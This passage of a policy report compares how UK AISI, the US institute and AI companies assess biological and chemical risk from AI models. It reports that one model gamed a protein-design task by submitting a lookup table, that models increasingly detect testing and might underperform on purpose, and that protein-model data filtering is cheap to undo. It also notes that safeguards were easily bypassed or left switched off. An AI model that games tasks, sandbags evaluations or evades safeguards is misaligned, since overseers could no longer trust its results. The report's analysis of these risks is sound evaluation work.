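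The RFdiffusion3 results show that a single score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of building a working generator, which the researchers counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% in its best attempt, but its proteins almost entirely lacked one of the two main structural elements of natural proteins. The time limit may also have been too short for anyone, since the original developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

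Agents might also have remembered the published code from their training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022, but in 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool. Memory is therefore less likely to explain the closed-source result, although that tool had the easiest measure.

Withholding the full paper made little difference. It lowered average fidelity on ProteinMPNN from 92.2% to 84.5% and had no clear effect on the other two tools. But every agent received the training data, which someone trying to copy a closed tool might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that withholding code is not enough by itself to control a tool's capabilities, and called for more work on controlling access to data.

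### Filtering the training data of protein models

The other October study, by AISI, the University of Oxford and others, examined a different kind of data control. Developers of open biological models sometimes leave data about viruses out of training so that the models learn little about them. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a model that learns patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with and without viral proteins in the training data.

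Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. When predicting the effects of mutations, a filtered model gained only 36% as much from scaling up as an unfiltered one on viral proteins, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. This is close to what a developer would want from a safeguard, since most legitimate protein research would lose little. But the loss varied across virus families, so an average can overstate the protection for a particular family.

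The safeguard was also easy to undo. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance on both kinds of prediction. The computing time cost more for larger models, but less than $100 even for the largest. An earlier study of text models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), had found that filtered models could withstand up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore what the filter had removed. But Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the filtering in those models would also cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it.

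## How UK, US and company assessments compare, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. Both institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, but only the US institute published its findings. In their November report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that the UK institute was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and they repeated the sentence in their report on o1 a month later.

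The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### The joint tests of late 2024

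For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, with a baseline from PhD-level experts. It chose five of the eight question sets, which contain 1,166 questions. The experts had used software for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages for those two sets.

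| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Molecular cloning | 33 | Weaker | Weaker on single attempts |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The models had to answer every question, but the experts could skip some. To make the scores comparable, the US institute gave experts, for each question they skipped, the points that random guessing would earn on average. An expert who answered 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and skipped 20 would score 60 + 20 × 0.25 = 65.

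Tools made a large difference on the sequence questions. Without them, Claude scored well below the experts, so testing it only without tools would have missed its best result. Tools barely helped o1 with cloning, but it matched the experts when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. This method helps when a model's wrong answers are spread across several options. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options will usually give the right answer most often. The match with the experts is approximate because the cloning set had only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

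The US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that models had gained some marks by ruling out options. This supports AISI's choice of written answers in its own question sets. However, strict marking may have exaggerated the fall, because many of o1's errors were tiny, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379.

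AISI later reported that a model had first outperformed experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, but at the end of that year the US institute found both Claude and o1 weaker than experts on protocol questions, which include troubleshooting. The findings are compatible because the institutes used different questions and different experts, so "better than experts" means little without those details. AISI has not published its results on the same two models, which would have been the obvious way to compare the methods.

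The US institute was cautious about its findings. It had limited time, and the version of o1 it received had trouble using tools. The institute remained uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk, and recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks.

### DualChem and later American work

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it formed with the US institute in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale kept the questions private, as AISI does with its own. DualChem consists of realistic dual-use questions, unlike older benchmarks, which contain openly harmful requests.

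Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. They generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. FedScoop gave no score for human experts, so these results don't show whether the best models beat specialists. AISI's expert baseline for chemistry isn't comparable because it comes from different questions.

Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use potential was, and when they did recognise it, they usually answered anyway. Answering isn't a failure in itself, since most people who ask such questions have good reasons. But Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern. Its research lead said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice could get. But the benchmark scores only the models' answers, so, like AISI's May 2024 test, it doesn't measure uplift.

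In an uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is self-reported, but it fits what Scale observed in chemistry.

Question sets also wear out as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

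P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is 3 units above a question's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time and one 4 units above succeeds 98% of the time, so the question hardly separates them. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a group of harder ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, so the fact that many tasks are no longer informative doesn't mean progress has stopped.

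### What the companies decided

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Anthropic and OpenAI base this decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. OpenAI's "High" rating covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, and its "Critical" rating mainly covers enabling experts to create new ones.

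| Date | Model | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reached Anthropic's threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Did not reach Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons |
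| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI determined that both were "High" |

Both companies made their 2025 decisions because they were uncertain about the risk, and neither claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice through every step of making a weapon. By 2026 both were making firmer judgements. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models had reached the "High" threshold and did not mention precaution.

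The evidence on novel weapons is harder to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but this is their opinion, and a group working without it would have been a better check.

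thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside could tell what result would have crossed the threshold. The threshold itself has also moved: the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include an update to its definition for novel weapons. Verdicts from before and after that change may not mean the same thing.

OpenAI has been trying harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have memorised them, but 21 is a small number. In another test, the research group Sequitur had the model carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. This tests planning and decisions but not manual skill.

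Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on the biology tests for the "High" level had slipped slightly, and worried that a model might underperform on purpose. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the possibility makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

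Outside testers provide a partial check. SecureBio, AISI's partner on *ReproBAIT*, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biology. SecureBio also found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full public protections had refused throughout.

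AISI's part in these recent assessments is less clear. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed AISI among three organisations that tested the underlying model before release, but did not say whether AISI's tests included biology. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list separate AISI sections on alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how well people can oversee its reasoning), neither of which covers the model's knowledge of biology.

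### Why the verdicts differ

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked the scores of anonymised models, while companies judge whether a particular named model has reached a threshold. A model can easily beat AISI's experts on biology questions and still fall short of a threshold for novel weapons, because the threshold concerns what someone could do with the model's help rather than how well it answers questions.

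AISI does not always keep models anonymous. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview in its petunia example, and it names models in its cyber-security results. The difference is probably because news of a model's hacking skill prompts companies to repair their networks, whereas naming the model most useful for dangerous biology would mainly help people looking for such a model. Without the names, readers can't check a company's assessment of a model's biological capabilities against AISI's findings on the same model.

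Companies also consider safeguards when they assess risk. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5.2, whose filters block most biology research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters and is sold to approved customers. Both versions have the same underlying capability, but the risk depends on who has access and what the filters block. In December 2025, AISI reported that biological safeguards had improved unevenly and that none it had tested was unbreakable.

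Safeguards can also fail because a company doesn't apply them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The chats were with contractors rather than the public, which limits the likely harm. But a verdict that relies on filters can be wrong if the company doesn't know where they are running.

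Stricter filters can also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, while still barring dual-use areas such as virology and toxicology. According to Help Net Security, biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in early testing, and Anthropic said protection was as robust as before. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving from refusing whole subjects to checking who the user is, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-sciences model.

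### UK policy after Bletchley

When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This changed little for chemistry and biology, which had been priorities from the start. The larger change was in how the government justified the work. At Bletchley it had joined other countries in warning of catastrophic harm, but in the title of its 2025 announcement it promised to tackle security risks "to unleash growth".

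Ministers took the same position in December 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed the *Frontier AI Trends Report* for offering evidence instead of speculation, and presented testing as a way to secure AI's benefits for growth and public services. He did not propose restricting scientific uses of the models.

The director general of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, put more weight on the threat in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning that AI could change the danger from biological weapons, though he said that what he feared had not yet happened. MI5 had also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year, which draws on AISI's expertise. The centre could fill a gap left by AISI's measurements of what models can do, because it takes an intelligence service to find out who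 wants to misuse them.

There is little public evidence about such people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic did not claim that the users in these cases intended harm, although ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) referred to "bad actors". The cases show that people make worrying requests, but they don't show that anyone came close to a weapon.

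The UK's main restriction in this area applies to materials, not AI models. Guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, though the government has kept the option of making it compulsory. This approach leaves researchers free to use AI and puts the barrier at the later stage when an attacker has to obtain physical materials. In 2024, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his co-authors proposed an earlier barrier through US federal oversight of the most concerning biological AI models, including reviews before release.

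On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to use AI for defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) acknowledges that AI could lower barriers to harmful activity, but says the lab will initially work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help against natural diseases as well as deliberate attacks. The lab adds no restrictions on models or the scientists who use them.

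### Company money and voluntary access

The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, so up to two-thirds of the backing comes from two companies whose models AISI tests. Most of the companies' contribution is in kind. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power, credits for using its models, and access to the most capable relevant ones. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

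This creates a dependence that a cash grant would not. A lab that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it hard to switch, and may hesitate to criticise them. The conflict would be serious if the lab judged whether those models were safe, but the government has given it other work and left testing to AISI. The Cabinet Office said the lab would be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move quickly, and with a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and the third sector. It also intends to seek philanthropic money. It did not explain how the lab would handle conflicts of interest, or what would happen if a company withdrew its support.

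A related problem is that AISI relies on companies to give it early access voluntarily. A company that disliked AISI's findings could offer less time with the next model or a less capable version of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar criticism in 2024 and argued for legal powers over access. AISI maintains that the companies alone are responsible for releases, which clarifies who is accountable but still leaves AISI with an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

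Some evidence suggests that AISI will publish uncomfortable results anyway. After OpenAI's pledge to the lab, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But a company might also welcome such a result as proof of its model's power, so it is an imperfect test of AISI's independence. Outsiders can't apply even this test in chemistry and biology, because AISI's trend results there don't name the models.
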